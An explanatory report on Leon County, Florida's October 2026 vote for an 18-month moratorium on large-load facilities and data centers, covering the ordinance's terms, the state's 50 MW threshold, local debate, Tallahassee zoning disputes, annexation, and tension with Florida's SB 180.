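# Leon County, Florida's 18-month pause on large data centers

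## What did Leon County approve, and what does it stop?

On October 13, 2026, the commissioners of Leon County, Florida, voted unanimously to stop taking applications for new large-scale data centers for 18 months. A data center is a building, or part of one, that mainly holds computers for processing, storing and sending digital information. The vote created a moratorium, a temporary legal stop on accepting or approving one kind of development while officials write rules for it. Harter reported in *Leon County commissioners approve data center moratorium* (2026), for the local television station WTXL, that the pause applies to new applications. Existing data centers can keep operating.

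Leon County, in northern Florida, contains Tallahassee, the state capital. An elected commission governs the county. It appears to have seven members, based on the 7–0 votes in Tallahassee Reports' *Leon County Commission Meeting Briefs* (2026) from March. The number who took part in the October vote is unconfirmed. The minutes of that meeting come before the commission on December 8, according to Leon County's *Agenda Search List*.

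The county's land rules apply only in its unincorporated area, which is the land outside Tallahassee's city limits. A developer with a site inside the city deals with the city commission, which rejected a similar motion, according to WTXL's *Leon County moves to pause large scale data centers*.

Companies have run data centers for decades, many of them no bigger than one floor of an office building. *Potential Impacts of Data Center Development on Florida Communities* (2026), a report by the land-planning advocacy group 1000 Friends of Florida, attributes the current expansion mainly to cloud storage and the rapid growth of artificial intelligence (AI). It also describes Florida as less of a hot spot for data centers than Virginia or Texas.

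AI makes individual sites bigger. Engineers train a large model by splitting the calculation across thousands of chips, which are best placed close together because they have to keep exchanging results. The chips draw power around the clock and give off nearly all of it as heat, so the site also needs a lot of cooling equipment. This is why the data centers described in Axios' *Pasco County weighs moratorium on AI data centers* (2026) are sprawling campuses with thousands of servers.

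Planners and utilities usually measure data centers by power, the rate at which they use electricity. One megawatt (MW) is one million watts, and a site running at 1 MW for an hour uses one megawatt-hour. Florida law counts a data center as large-scale at 50 MW or more. A site running steadily at 50 MW would use 1,200 megawatt-hours a day, or about 438,000 a year.

### The gap in the county's rules

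Two documents largely determine what a landowner in unincorporated Leon County may build. The first is the comprehensive plan, a long-range plan that Florida law requires each local government to adopt and follow in its land decisions. Leon County shares its plan, the Tallahassee-Leon County Planning Department's *Tallahassee-Leon County 2050 Comprehensive Plan* (2026), with the city of Tallahassee. The plan dates from July 1990, and the two governments amend it every year. The second is the county's Land Development Code, which contains its land development regulations, the zoning and building-site rules that put the plan into effect.

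County staff reviewed both documents before the commission first voted on a pause in July. They found that neither addresses data centers or "large load customers" of any size, WTXL reported. A developer could therefore have applied to build a very large data center, and staff would have had to judge the application by rules with no category for it.

The developer would still have had to go through the county's Type C or Type D review for large developments, which includes public notice out to 1,000 feet from the site. But county staff found that the rules behind those reviews contain no noise standard, water requirement or distance from homes written specifically for data centers.

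The pause gives the county time to write data center regulations. In July, commissioners told staff to spend 12 months developing them and to bring them back before the moratorium expires, according to WFSU's *Leon commissioners to pursue data center moratorium, block Flock camera grant funding* (2026).

### The terms of the ordinance

The pause lasts 18 months, according to both the county's records and news reports. Other terms are less certain because the public summaries of the ordinance are short.

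Leon County listed its October 13 item as the final hearing on a moratorium on "Large-Load Customer Facilities, including Large-Scale Data Centers". That title covers more than the data centers in the headlines. SB 484, Florida's 2026 data center law, defines a large load customer as any electricity customer with an expected monthly peak of 50 MW or more at one location, whatever the customer uses the power for. If the ordinance's operative clauses match its title, the county has also stopped taking applications for steel mills and hydrogen plants of that size. This may never matter in practice, but a manufacturer looking at land in Leon County would want to know it.

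The size threshold is very probably 50 MW, though the figure in the adopted text is unconfirmed. Palm Beach County's *ULDC Revisions Staff Report* (2026), written for an August hearing, lists Leon among local governments that had already adopted moratoria, at 18 months and 50 MW. Leon's commissioners had only voted on July 14 to begin the process, with two public hearings still to come, so those figures describe a proposal. The October title also points to 50 MW, because it uses the state's term "large load customer," which the state defines using a 50 MW threshold.

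A big project can need several approvals: an amendment to the comprehensive plan, a rezoning, approval of the site plan, then building permits. Pausing one of these is much weaker than pausing all of them, but the news reports on Leon's pause refer only to "applications". Under Palm Beach's draft, the county would not "accept, process, or approve" any zoning application for a large-scale data center, or any related amendment to the comprehensive plan. It is unclear whether Leon's clause is as broad.

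**Applications already filed.** After the July vote, WTXL's *Leon County Commission objects to annexation, halts large data centers* (2026) described a halt to "all large data center projects", while Harter's October report described a pause on new applications. The two descriptions differ only if a developer had already filed. Under Palm Beach's draft, staff keep reviewing an application under the old rules if they had found it complete before the ordinance took effect. They stop work on all others. That cutoff is sensible and protects developers who have already spent money on a full application, but Leon's commissioners may have chosen a different one.

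**Power plants for data centers.** Some developers build their own power plant beside a data center. The October title does not mention these plants, and "large load customer" describes them poorly because they supply electricity rather than take it. Unless the ordinance names them separately, a developer could argue that the pause does not cover a plant on its own, though there would be little reason to build one without the data center it was meant to serve.

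Eighteen months from October 13, 2026 is April 13, 2028, but the pause may expire a few days later. Unless the commissioners choose a later date, a Florida county ordinance generally takes effect when the clerk files it with the state, which the clerk must do within ten days. Clay County (2026) relied on this general rule for its own data center moratorium in June. If Leon did the same, the pause will end between April 13 and April 23, 2028.

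Palm Beach's draft expires after a year or when new data center rules take effect, whichever comes first. It is unconfirmed whether Leon County's pause has a similar clause. Leon's staff have 12 months to finish their work, so if they are on time, the commissioners could adopt new rules late in 2027, months before the 18-month pause ends in April 2028. If the pause has an early-end clause, the county would then start taking applications again at once. Otherwise, it would keep turning developers away until April unless the commissioners voted to lift the pause.

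Palm Beach's planners also exempted property damaged by Hurricanes Debby, Helene or Milton, to comply with a 2025 state law on storm recovery. It is unclear whether Leon's ordinance has the same exemption.

### How Florida counts 50 megawatts

How the state measures the threshold determines which projects the pause would catch. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), the full text of SB 484, defines a "large load customer" as an electricity customer and a "large-scale data center" as "a single location, with a data center on site", each with an anticipated monthly peak of at least 50 MW, measured in 15-minute averages.

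The test divides the month into 15-minute intervals and uses the highest average draw among them, so one interval averaging above 50 MW puts a site over the threshold. A brief surge above 50 MW doesn't necessarily do so. If a site draws 60 MW for five minutes and 44 MW for the next ten, its average is 49.3 MW, just under the threshold. If it draws 46 MW for those ten minutes instead, the average is 50.7 MW and the site is over.

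The definitions also depend on "anticipated" load, which at the application stage is a forecast that will normally come first from the developer. They include no method for checking that forecast. They also don't say how to treat a campus that opens at 40 MW with plans to reach 200 MW. A sensible reading would count the full 200 MW, since that is the load the developer anticipates, but the county could defend that reading more easily if its own rules stated it.

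Then there is the question of whose load to add together. Legislators excluded load "aggregated across multiple locations owned by the same customer". They included all the customers at one location who have a colocation agreement, meaning an arrangement in which several companies keep their equipment at a shared site. Three projects built from 30 MW pieces come out like this:

| Project | Load the state counts | Large-scale? |
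|---|---|---|
| One site with a 30 MW data center | 30 MW | No |
| One site with two tenants, each at 30 MW | 60 MW | Yes |
| Two separate sites with one owner, each at 30 MW | 30 MW at each site | No |

The second row assumes that both tenants peak in the same 15 minutes. That is nearly true for data centers, because they tend to run at a fairly even level day and night.

In the third row, the owner's two sites would draw as much power as the two tenants, and could take as much water, yet neither site would reach the threshold. Legislators did bar customers from splitting the load at a single location into several smaller connections to avoid the "large load" label, so one 60 MW building with two 30 MW feeds still counts as 60 MW. But they did not define "single location". Under a county moratorium, a county planner would probably be the first to have to decide whether two 30 MW buildings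 that a company put up on neighboring parcels, with a road between them, were one location or two.

The definition of a large-scale data center also counts the load of the whole location, even if the data center is only part of it. Read literally, the definition would make a factory that draws 46 MW a large-scale data center once its owner adds a 5 MW server hall, which probably nobody intended. This would make no difference to Leon's pause if the ordinance covers every large load customer, because the factory would then count as one anyway.

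### The data centers already in Tallahassee

Tallahassee has four data centers, all of which WTXL describes as small. Lumen, a telecommunications company, owns two, at 619 Mabry Street and 1416 South Adams Street. Pavlov Media, an internet provider, has one at 215 West Carolina Street. EdgeConneX, which began by building data centers close to the people who use them, has one at 1531 Commonwealth Business Drive.

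Small data centers in towns typically hold network equipment, store copies of popular material so that it loads quickly, or rent space to local businesses. Operators want them near customers because distance adds delay. Being near users matters less for an AI campus, particularly one used to train models. Developers of these campuses look first for a lot of land and a very large supply of electricity, so they may consider rural counties.

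The October vote does not affect the four existing data centers, because they already operate and the county's land rules don't apply inside the city limits. It probably also allows more like them in the unincorporated area. If the ordinance uses the state's threshold, a company can still apply during the pause to build a small data center there, or one as large as 45 MW. Until the new regulations take effect, county staff would have to review a 45 MW application under the current plan and code, in which they found nothing about data centers.

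## How did a one-year proposal become an 18-month ordinance?

Commission chair Christian Caban proposed a one-year pause on June 9, 2026. On July 14 commissioners voted to begin the process. The pause grew to 18 months at that meeting, probably because commissioners were giving staff a full year just to draft the new rules. They adopted the ordinance on October 13, at the second of two public hearings.

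### June: a letter from the chair

Leon County's *Agenda Regular Public Meeting* (2026) for June 9 lists sidewalks, library equipment and a school tax referendum, but not data centers. It leaves time near the end for commissioners to raise their own business. Before the meeting, Caban released a letter, quoted in WTXL's *Leon County commissioners propose 1-year moratorium on data center projects*, arguing that local governments increasingly face long-term decisions about land and utilities for an industry that is changing faster than public policy can follow.

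Commissioners agreed to put a one-year moratorium on the agenda for their next meeting and asked the county attorney what the county would have to do to impose one legally. They did not yet have an ordinance to vote on.

This first version may have been broader than the final one. On June 11, WTXL described a proposal to stop "approval of any data center developments", along with power generation projects meant to serve them. The title of the October ordinance suggests that the county later excluded small data centers and added other very large users of electricity. But the June report also called the proposal a pause on large-scale development, so the difference may only be in wording.

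Nearby counties were also moving to restrict data centers. In Jackson County, to the west, commissioners voted on May 26 to move forward with a pause starting July 1, and they held the first hearing on it on June 9, the same day as Caban's proposal, according to Washington County News (2026). The pause was not yet in place when WTXL's report on the June 9 meeting counted Jackson among the counties that had already imposed one. In Wakulla County, Leon's neighbor to the south, commissioners voted unanimously to have staff draft an outright ban after reading an analysis that warned of "depletion of local water and power grids", WTXL's *Wakulla County commissioners move towards banning data centers* reported. Tallahassee's city commission rejected a motion like Caban's on June 10.

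By early July, candidates for local office were commenting on data centers, Jordan (2026) reported for the public radio station WFSU in *Data center discussions are being held around the Big Bend*.

### July: a year of work and an 18-month pause

The commission's next regular meeting was on July 14. This time Leon County's *Agenda Regular Public Meeting* (2026), which the county posted a week ahead, listed the subject as a separate item titled "Report Regarding Data Centers and Consideration of a Moratorium". The county administrator, the county attorney and the department that reviews development shared responsibility for the item.

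The staff finding that news outlets reported was that neither the county's code nor its comprehensive plan addressed data centers. In WTXL's preview of the meeting, Caban said both documents needed to define data centers, especially the large ones built for AI.

That preview still described a one-year moratorium. At the meeting, commissioners voted unanimously to begin the process for an 18-month moratorium and told staff to spend 12 months developing possible regulations. It is unconfirmed whether staff recommended the longer period or a commissioner asked for it during the debate, and no public explanation for the change has been found.

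The calendar offers a good explanation, though. Staff's draft does not bind anyone until commissioners hold hearings and adopt it, and the pause has to last until then or the gap in the rules opens again. The moratorium itself, a short ordinance with no technical standards to argue over, took three months to get from the July vote to adoption. Rules on noise, water and distance from homes would probably take at least as long. The time available for adopting them depends on when the 12 months began, which is also unconfirmed:

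| Start of staff's 12 months | Draft rules due | Time left under a one-year pause | Time left under an 18-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 14, 2026 (vote to begin) | July 14, 2027 | 3 months | 9 months |
| October 13, 2026 (adoption) | October 13, 2027 | None | 6 months |

With a one-year pause, commissioners would have had to adopt the rules as quickly as they adopted the moratorium, without any setbacks, or extend the pause. News reports on the July vote put the start of the 12 months in July, so the first row is more likely.

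Even 18 months could be tight if the county also wants to change its comprehensive plan. According to Leon County's July newsletter (2026), applications for the plan's 2027 amendment cycle were due by August 28, 2026, about six weeks after the vote. The 2026 amendments had their adoption hearing on June 9. If later cycles follow the same calendar, an amendment that missed the August deadline would come up for adoption around June 2028, two months after the pause ends. The commissioners may be able to start an amendment outside this cycle, since the deadline was for people requesting changes. Whether staff met the August deadline is unconfirmed.

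Legal caution may also have limited the pause to 18 months. When commissioners in Marion County, in central Florida, discussed their own data center moratorium, 352today reported that courts had upheld pauses of up to 18 months in similar cases. If Leon's attorney gave similar advice, 18 months would have been the longest pause with some legal precedent.

### Why the county needed two hearings

The moratorium needed two public hearings. Most of the ordinances and resolutions on the county's June and July agendas needed only one, and the agendas list them as a "First and Only Public Hearing", including changes to the county charter and to fire and sewer charges. Florida's statute on county ordinances requires two advertised hearings, at least ten days apart, when a county proposes to change the list of uses it permits or prohibits in a zoning category. A moratorium on large data centers has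 much the same effect while it lasts. Marion County's attorney, Matthew Minter, advised commissioners there that a moratorium must go through the same process as other land development regulations, which in Marion includes a review committee as well as public hearings.

The choice of legal form can greatly change the timetable. In Escambia County, at the western end of the Florida Panhandle, the county attorney planned to write a data center ban as a general regulatory ordinance instead of a moratorium. Rick's Blog, a Pensacola news site, reported that her schedule included a July 23 request to set a hearing and an August 6 hearing, without planning board review. Leon County's slower process gave residents two formal chances to speak.

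The county's summer calendar also delayed the proposal. The commission had no regular meeting between July 14 and September 15, so the first hearing took place nine weeks after the vote that called for it. In *Leon County neighbors to weigh in on proposed 18-month data center moratorium*, Chaney (2026) described that hearing as residents' first say on the proposal and wrote that commissioners had been studying the effects of data centers on water, power and noise. It was the first formal hearing, but residents could already have spoken for up to three minutes each at the June and July meetings.

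What residents said at the two hearings is unconfirmed. The best record of a resident's view is WTXL's interview with Scott Hannahs, a retiree, before the July vote. He worried about noise, overuse of the aquifer that supplies the area's drinking water, and whether residents would be "on the hook" for another power plant. He saw little benefit to offset these problems. One interview can't represent a county, but his concerns resemble the reasons WTXL gave for opposition nationally. WTXL cited a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of AI data centers in their area.

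The second hearing, on October 13, ended in the unanimous vote that Harter reported. The length of the pause had not changed since July. The vote came three weeks before the November 3 general election.

### What the supporters wanted from it

Although the votes were unanimous, there was some disagreement about what the pause is for. In June, Caban argued that the county should have the right infrastructure in place "before these conversations even begin happening". He wanted to know how a large data center would affect the water supply and the power grid, and what the county would have to build. He also argued that data centers are "extremely unpopular with taxpayers and voters", and that commissioners owed it to those people to gather the facts. Unpopularity is a fair reason for an elected official to look into something, but it is weak evidence about what a data center would do to Leon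 County.

Caban told WTXL that the pause was about planning and not about opposing technology, but in the same interview he said its purpose was to tell big companies that the county "right now is not for sale". By July he was saying that data centers were bad for the environment and were driving up utility bills in surrounding communities. A developer reading those remarks could reasonably wonder how open the chair was to persuasion.

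Commissioner Nick Maddox was undecided. He told the July meeting that he did not know enough to rule out data centers but would not approve one without more research and a better plan for where they should go and how the county would use them, WFSU reported. His position most closely fits the usual purpose of a moratorium. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes that purpose in *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* as time to update local codes, change zoning or write other regulations. It recommends a pause of at least 180 days so that residents have a meaningful chance to take part, and notes that the process can end in a ban, as it did in Groton, Connecticut.

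Commissioner Brian Welch voted for the pause with the most reluctance. He called data centers the political class's "topic du jour" and warned against "creating a boogeyman out of an idea". He wanted staff to study the benefits as well as the harms, and he said he would revisit the pause if a proposal offered a tangible benefit that the county could verify and regulate.

That condition would be hard to meet during the pause. Developers normally submit a proposal as an application, with site plans and technical studies that staff can check, but the county has stopped accepting applications for large data centers. A developer who wanted to satisfy Welch would have to make the case informally, and commissioners would then have to amend or repeal the ordinance, which would require more notice and hearings. They would also be judging the project's benefits before adopting any standard for doing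 so. Welch's exception is possible, but it would probably have to wait for the new rules.

Eddie Gonzalez Loumiet, chair of the Greater Tallahassee Chamber of Commerce and chairman of the company Ruvos, told WTXL that he saw the moratorium as a chance to learn what data centers do to a community. His comments suggest that the Chamber did not campaign against the pause. He did worry that it would send the message that the county was "closed for business". He proposed that the county invite data center companies to send experts, and explain to them the current limits of its electricity and water systems.

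Inviting the companies would be useful whatever one thinks of data centers, because they have information the county lacks, such as how much water a given cooling design uses. They also have a stake in the answers, so staff would need someone independent to check them. None of the local reports on the pause quotes a data center company, so Gonzalez Loumiet comes closest to speaking for the industry in the public debate.

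Environmental advocates wanted the pause for some of the same reasons as Caban. Kim Ross of Rethink Energy Florida, a clean energy group, raised concerns about how much energy and water data centers use. Erin Ryan, who heads environmental programs at Florida State University's law school, told WFSU that a large data center would compete directly with homes and farms for water from the aquifer. Ross also objected to secrecy, saying that people often do not hear about a data center until construction has begun and that neighborhoods get no say.

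Jackson County's experience gives that complaint some support, since its debate began in May over a proposed development area whose company had not been publicly identified. Leon's review of large developments requires public notice, but a 1,000-foot notice radius is small for a project whose demands on water and power could affect the whole county. The notice also comes only after a developer has applied. The pause keeps a project from going through unnoticed while it lasts, but only a disclosure rule would make a developer identify itself earlier.

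### Was there anything to stop?

No large data center project appears to have been pending in Leon County when commissioners acted. None of the news reports from June to October mentions one. The commissioners' remarks also suggest there was none, since Welch spoke of what he would do "if a proposal came forward" and Caban wanted the infrastructure settled before conversations began. A private approach to county officials or a landowner is harder to rule out, because developers often keep early inquiries confidential.

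The most serious objection to the pause is that nobody has proposed a large data center in the county. Staff time is limited, and a year of work on these rules takes time away from other work. The announcement may also discourage companies that would have brought a smaller or better project. And if staff write the rules without a real site to consider, they may miss important problems and include requirements that don't matter.

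Taylor County, southeast of Leon, also had no active proposal when residents asked its commissioners at a July 6 meeting for a moratorium through the end of the year. The motion failed 2–2, according to Perry Newspapers' *County to talk data centers at workshop* (2026), and the commission turned to a workshop instead. The workshop lets Taylor study the subject without sending Gonzalez Loumiet's "closed for business" message, but the county would review any application filed in the meantime under its existing rules.

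The case for acting early depends on the fact that a moratorium usually applies only to future applications. A county that waits for a controversial project before it acts may find that its moratorium doesn't cover that project. DeSoto County, in southwest Florida, approved a one-year pause on July 28 after months of public opposition to a data center project of more than 800 acres. Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto approves data center moratorium, but controversial project can advance* (2026) reported that the pause does not apply to the rezoning applications for that project. DeSoto is an imperfect example, because the county had supported the project and tried to speed it through, so its commissioners may not have wanted to stop it. Still, Palm Beach County's draft has a similar exception for complete applications.

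Jacksonville Today's *St. Johns County is latest to consider moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that Ann Taylor, a commissioner in that county on Florida's northeast coast, urged her colleagues to act before any developer submitted a proposal, and that in June they agreed unanimously to discuss a one-year block at a later meeting. Leon took some risk that developers would file first, because Caban announced his intentions in June and the ordinance did not pass until October. Developers had 18 weeks to file, but none is known to have done so.

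Acting early also does little harm if no developers are waiting to apply. Palm Beach County's staff estimated that their one-year pause would prevent two businesses from filing applications. At that rate, an 18-month pause would affect three. Leon's figure is probably lower, and may be zero, because Palm Beach has several times Leon's population and had already received applications for large data centers. If the pause stops nothing because no developer wants to come, as the objection goes, then it also places almost no burden on developers. The main remaining drawbacks are the staff time and any effect on the county's reputation with other employers, which nobody has measured.

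The pause may also be unnecessary because a zoning code can in effect prohibit a use by not listing it. Alachua County, home of Gainesville, reads its own code this way. The code lists the uses allowed in each zoning district and permits others that are similar. Large-scale data centers are not listed, and the county considers them too different from the listed uses in size, intensity, operating hours, traffic and demand for public services. It concludes that nobody can build one there until it changes both its plan and its code, a restriction that has no expiry date and did not require a moratorium.

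Leon might have been able to take Alachua's position, depending on how its code treats unlisted uses. But that position depends on the county's argument that data centers aren't similar to the uses its code allows. A developer could reply that a data center is much like a warehouse or a telecommunications building, which are ordinary industrial uses. The county would then have to defend its interpretation against a particular applicant with money at stake. An ordinance that names large data centers leaves much less to argue about, but it also gives Leon a deadline that Alachua doesn't have.

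## Could a large data center still be built inside Tallahassee?

A large data center might still be built inside Tallahassee. The county's pause almost certainly does not apply inside the city limits, and the city has not adopted its own. Tallahassee's city manager says the city's rules already prohibit data centers, but a developer could get approval under those rules in at least two ways, through a planning official or through the city commission.

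The exact wording of the county ordinance on where it applies is unconfirmed, but Leon's land rules normally apply only outside the city, and a county pause usually has the same limit. Axios reported that a pause Pasco County, near Tampa, considered in June would have halted permits only in unincorporated Pasco.

### The city's 3–2 vote

On June 10, the day after Caban proposed the county's pause, Jeremy Matlow, then a city commissioner, made a motion for a similar pause inside the city. The city commission rejected it 3–2. Commissioners who voted no said the city's land code already prevents large data centers from being built, WTXL reported.

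Matlow presumably cast one of the two votes in favor, and Jack Porter may have cast the other, though the roll call is unconfirmed. Matlow and Porter were the minority in another 3–2 vote, over a large annexation of county land into the city, according to Tallahassee Reports' *City Votes 3-2 to Set Public Hearing for Annexation of 1,700 Acres*.

The city has taken no known action on data centers since June, but its commission has changed. *Tallahassee swears in new city commission as progressive majority takes control* (Wood, 2026) reported that Matlow became mayor on November 16 and PJ Perez took Matlow's former seat. If Porter did support the June motion, Perez's vote would now be enough to pass a new one, but Perez's position on data centers is unknown. *Mayor-elect and commissioners outline goals* (Smith, 2026) listed the incoming commission's priorities as public safety, affordability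 and infrastructure, so a pause may not come up soon.

### The dispute over a code that doesn't mention data centers

City Manager Reese Goad said data centers "cannot exist in Tallahassee today" under the comprehensive plan and land use ordinances. Matlow called this incorrect. He said the land code doesn't define data centers, and that developers elsewhere in the country put them wherever the zoning is industrial. Tallahassee also has industrial zoning.

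Goad's statement is probably wrong if taken literally. Leon County has four data centers, all small, and their street addresses suggest that at least some are inside the city. He was probably talking about large ones. But a small data center inside the city would show that leaving the words "data center" out of a code doesn't necessarily keep every data center out. It may have opened before the current rules, or the city may have classed it as something the code does list, such as a communications facility. In the second case, the developer of a much larger site could ask for the same classification.

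The comprehensive plan that the city shares with the county doesn't address data centers either, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Goad's case therefore depends on treating any use the rules don't mention as prohibited.

In a 2025 email, the city's planning department wrote that the zoning and land regulations would "need to be amended" at the commission's direction. This could support Goad, if the planners meant that the city would have to change its rules before anyone could build a data center, or Matlow, if they meant that it would have to change them to control data centers. WTXL quoted only that part of the email.

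### How zoning codes handle unlisted uses

Many zoning codes prohibit any use not listed for a district. Because amending the code for each new kind of business would be slow, many codes also let officials approve an unlisted use that closely resembles a listed one.

Two small Florida cities, Milton and Gretna, prohibit unlisted uses but make exceptions for similar ones, according to copies of their codes on Zoneomics, a website that republishes local zoning rules. The *Milton City Zoning Code* makes an exception for uses "substantially similar" to permitted ones, and the *Gretna City Zoning Code* has a test for "materially similar" uses. In North Carolina, Raleigh's *Sec. 6.1.2. Use Determination* lists factors for the zoning administrator to compare, including the proposed use's characteristics and how much space it takes up.

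Under codes like these, a city that wants to refuse a data center has to show that the use is not listed and is not similar to any listed use.

Other Florida cities have faced the same problem. In Lakeland, City Attorney Palmer Davis said staff already considered data centers prohibited because the code does not list them, but the city still adopted a pause, according to LkldNow's *Lakeland approves one-year moratorium on data centers*. North Port's code has no standards for data centers, and a developer applied to build an 896,000-square-foot one there, Sarasota Magazine's *Data Debate* reported. City Attorney Michael Fuino warned that halting the application completely could expose North Port to a legal challenge.

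### What Tallahassee's code allows

Goad's argument is strong in some districts. The code has a schedule for these districts, a grid showing which uses each one permits, and an unmarked use "is not allowable within the district", according to Zoneomics' *Tallahassee City Zoning Code*. Zoneomics shows a similar rule in the county's code for unincorporated land, so the county could have tried Goad's argument instead of adopting a pause.

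Even in those districts, a schedule could permit a data center without using the words. The schedules identify businesses by their Standard Industrial Classification, a federal numbering system last revised in 1987, which has an entry for data processing services. Whether any of the city's schedules includes that entry is unconfirmed.

The code also exempts a long list of districts from the rule about unmarked uses, including M-1, the light industrial district. M-1 is one of the city's industrial districts and the kind Matlow described. A 2024 copy of the City of Tallahassee's *Section 10-260 M-1 Light Industrial* lists 33 kinds of permitted use, including warehouses, research laboratories, and "communications and utilities", but not data centers. A 34th entry allows other uses that the city's land use administrator considers "of a similar and compatible nature". Matlow is therefore right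 that an undefined use can be allowed in M-1, provided the administrator agrees.

The district's size limits would allow a large building on a large enough site. M-1 allows three stories and, for most uses, 20,000 square feet of floor space per acre. At that ratio, a data center the size of North Port's would need about 45 acres. It would need about 18 if the administrator treated it as a warehouse, for which the limit is 50,000 square feet per acre. A site without central sewer service is limited to 2,500 square feet of nonresidential building, so a large project would need a sewer connection. The city's electric utility would also have to be able to supply it.

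The best argument against a large data center in M-1 is the district's stated purpose, which excludes heavy industrial operations. An administrator could reasonably decide that a site drawing 50 MW or more, with its own cooling plant and backup generators, is heavy industry.

The city's land use administrator, rather than elected officials, would make the initial decision. The administrator determines which uses the code permits, and an applicant can appeal to the city's board of adjustment and appeals, according to Zoneomics' *Administration and Enforcement*. Goad's public position suggests that city staff would refuse a large data center, but the board could overrule them.

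The other option is a planned unit development, a custom zoning district that the city commission approves for a particular project. It generally requires at least three acres and can include any use consistent with the comprehensive plan. The planning commission and the city commission each hold a public hearing, and the city must notify owners and tenants within 1,000 feet. City commissioners can attach conditions or refuse. The main legal dispute would probably be over whether a use not mentioned in the plan can be consistent with it.

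Both possibilities contradict Goad's claim that data centers "cannot exist" in the city, but neither assures a developer of approval. The city could settle the disagreement by amending its code to name large data centers, if state law permits the restriction it chooses. Either the city commission or the planning commission can start that amendment. A developer could also propose an amendment allowing data centers, and the planning commission would have to consider it at a public hearing.

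### Would Alachua's reasoning work in Tallahassee?

Alachua County reached the same conclusion as Goad but published its reasons, which compare large data centers with the uses its code allows. Tallahassee's administrator would have to make the same comparison in M-1, and the result depends on what that district already permits:

| Point of comparison | Closest uses in M-1 | How a large data center compares |
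|---|---|---|
| Building size | Warehouses, distribution facilities | Often similar |
| Operating hours | Airports, sewage treatment plants | Similar, since all can run day and night |
| Traffic | Distribution facilities | Probably less once open |
| Demand for public services | Utilities, sewage treatment plants | Probably much more electricity |

A developer would have a good answer on the first three points. LkldNow reported that one argument in Lakeland's debate for allowing some smaller data centers was that they could reuse warehouses and generate fewer truck trips than another distribution center. Tallahassee would do better to base a refusal on electricity, water and the purpose of the district. Putting those reasons in writing before anyone applies would also help, because a court might be more skeptical of an interpretation the city first announced in response to a particular project.

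### Moving land from the county into the city

A landowner outside Tallahassee can petition the city for voluntary annexation. If the city commission adopts an ordinance annexing the land, the city makes future land use decisions there. This could give a developer a way around the county's pause.

A single annexation petition can cover a lot of land. On July 14, the day county commissioners voted to begin the moratorium process, they also considered a request to annex five parcels totaling 1,741.9 acres in northern Leon County. That is about 2.7 square miles, roughly twice the size of the DeSoto County data center site. No report connects the request with a data center, and the county listed the annexation and the moratorium as separate agenda items.

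The city had sent the petition to the county on May 5, according to the City of Tallahassee's *Cedar Hill and Meridian County Annexation Transmittal Letter* (2026). WTXL reported that county staff concluded the proposed boundaries did not meet Florida's annexation requirements, and that commissioners objected unanimously. Commissioner Rick Minor worried about leaving pockets of county land surrounded by the city, where the county would still have to provide fire service, according to WFSU (2026). In WTXL's *Tallahassee annexation proposal for nearly 1,800 acres raises growth concerns*, Caban said he could not remember another city annexation request that reached the county commission with a staff recommendation to deny it.

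The county could not veto the annexation request. Its objection started negotiations with the city, with non-binding mediation to follow if needed. If those failed, the city commission could still vote to annex, and any remaining legal dispute could go to court, according to WTXL's *Leon County votes against annexation but the debate continues with the city*.

WTXL's *Orchard Pond annexation withdrawn* reported that the owner, Orchard Pond LLC, withdrew its annexation request on August 24, and that its attorney cited the county's continued concerns in a letter. Porter thought the owner would probably submit another request, depending partly on the November elections.

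Under section 171.062 of the Florida Statutes, county land use and zoning regulations stay in force on annexed land until the city adopts a comprehensive plan amendment that includes the area. If the moratorium counts as one of those regulations, it would continue to apply until then.

A developer could challenge this. If the ordinance only tells county staff not to accept applications, the developer could argue that it does not bind the city staff who would handle an application after annexation. The developer could also argue that no plan amendment is needed, because the city and county share a plan that already covers the land. How a court would decide either point is unclear.

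If the city does need an amendment, a developer starting now would probably gain nothing by annexing, because the next regular amendment cycle still open to requests would probably reach adoption after the county's pause ends. An amendment outside the regular cycle might be faster but would require the city's cooperation. The city commission would also have to approve the annexation, and two of the members who would vote on it, Matlow and Porter, opposed even holding a hearing on the 1,741.9 acres. For now, annexation could get a developer around the pause only if a majority of the city commission wanted the project.

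## Does Florida law allow a county to pause data centers?

The answer is unsettled. No court is known to have ruled on a Florida data center pause, and two state laws support opposite answers. SB 180, which legislators passed in 2025 to speed up hurricane recovery, stops local governments from making their land rules stricter. In SB 484, the 2026 data center law, legislators wrote that local governments keep their planning authority over very large users of electricity. Leon County's pause is probably lawful if SB 484 overrides SB 180 or if SB 180 never covered this kind of pause.

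This question would have been easier to answer before 2025, when a county mainly had to hold the required hearings, have a genuine planning purpose and keep the pause to a reasonable length.

### What SB 180 prohibits

The main restrictions are in section 28 of *Chapter 2025-190* (Florida Legislature, 2025), the enacted text of SB 180. They apply to every county listed in the federal disaster declarations for Hurricanes Debby, Helene and Milton, and to the cities in those counties. The declarations included every county in Florida, as Busch (2026) pointed out in *Local community planning has a double standard in Florida*. Busch works for 1000 Friends of Florida, which wants the law changed.

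Before October 1, 2027, these governments may not "propose or adopt":

- a "moratorium on construction, reconstruction, or redevelopment of any property damaged by such hurricanes"
- "more restrictive or burdensome" amendments to a comprehensive plan or land development regulations
- "more restrictive or burdensome" procedures for reviewing or approving site plans, development permits or development orders

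Changes that private owners request for their own property are exempt. Any other measure that breaks these rules is "null and void ab initio", meaning it never had legal force.

The moratorium clause covers only property that the three hurricanes damaged, although many descriptions of it are broader. A county can therefore pause building on undamaged land without violating that clause. Leon's pause is most vulnerable to a legal challenge over damaged property, unless its ordinance exempts that property, as Palm Beach County's draft does.

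It is less clear whether a pause on undamaged land is also a "more restrictive or burdensome" amendment or procedure. A challenger would point out that Florida's planning act defines land development regulations as ordinances on "any aspect of development", and that refusing every application is about as restrictive as a procedure can be. Leon County also held the two hearings that Florida requires for changes to permitted uses, which weakens any argument that the ordinance isn't a land development regulation.

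The county could reply that legislators dealt with moratoria separately and chose to bar only those on damaged property. If every moratorium already violated the other two clauses, the moratorium clause would be pointless, and courts try to avoid reading any part of a law that way. The argument is reasonable, but legislators often write overlapping prohibitions to be safe.

Anyone who lives or owns a business in the county can sue. Plaintiffs normally have to show irreparable harm to get a preliminary injunction, which blocks a measure while the case is pending. SB 180 entitles them to one once they file "a complaint showing a violation". A county that loses also pays the plaintiff's reasonable attorney fees, unless the plaintiff sent written notice and the county quickly withdrew the measure. For a moratorium already in force, the county has 14 days after the notice to announce a repeal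 and another 14 to complete it.

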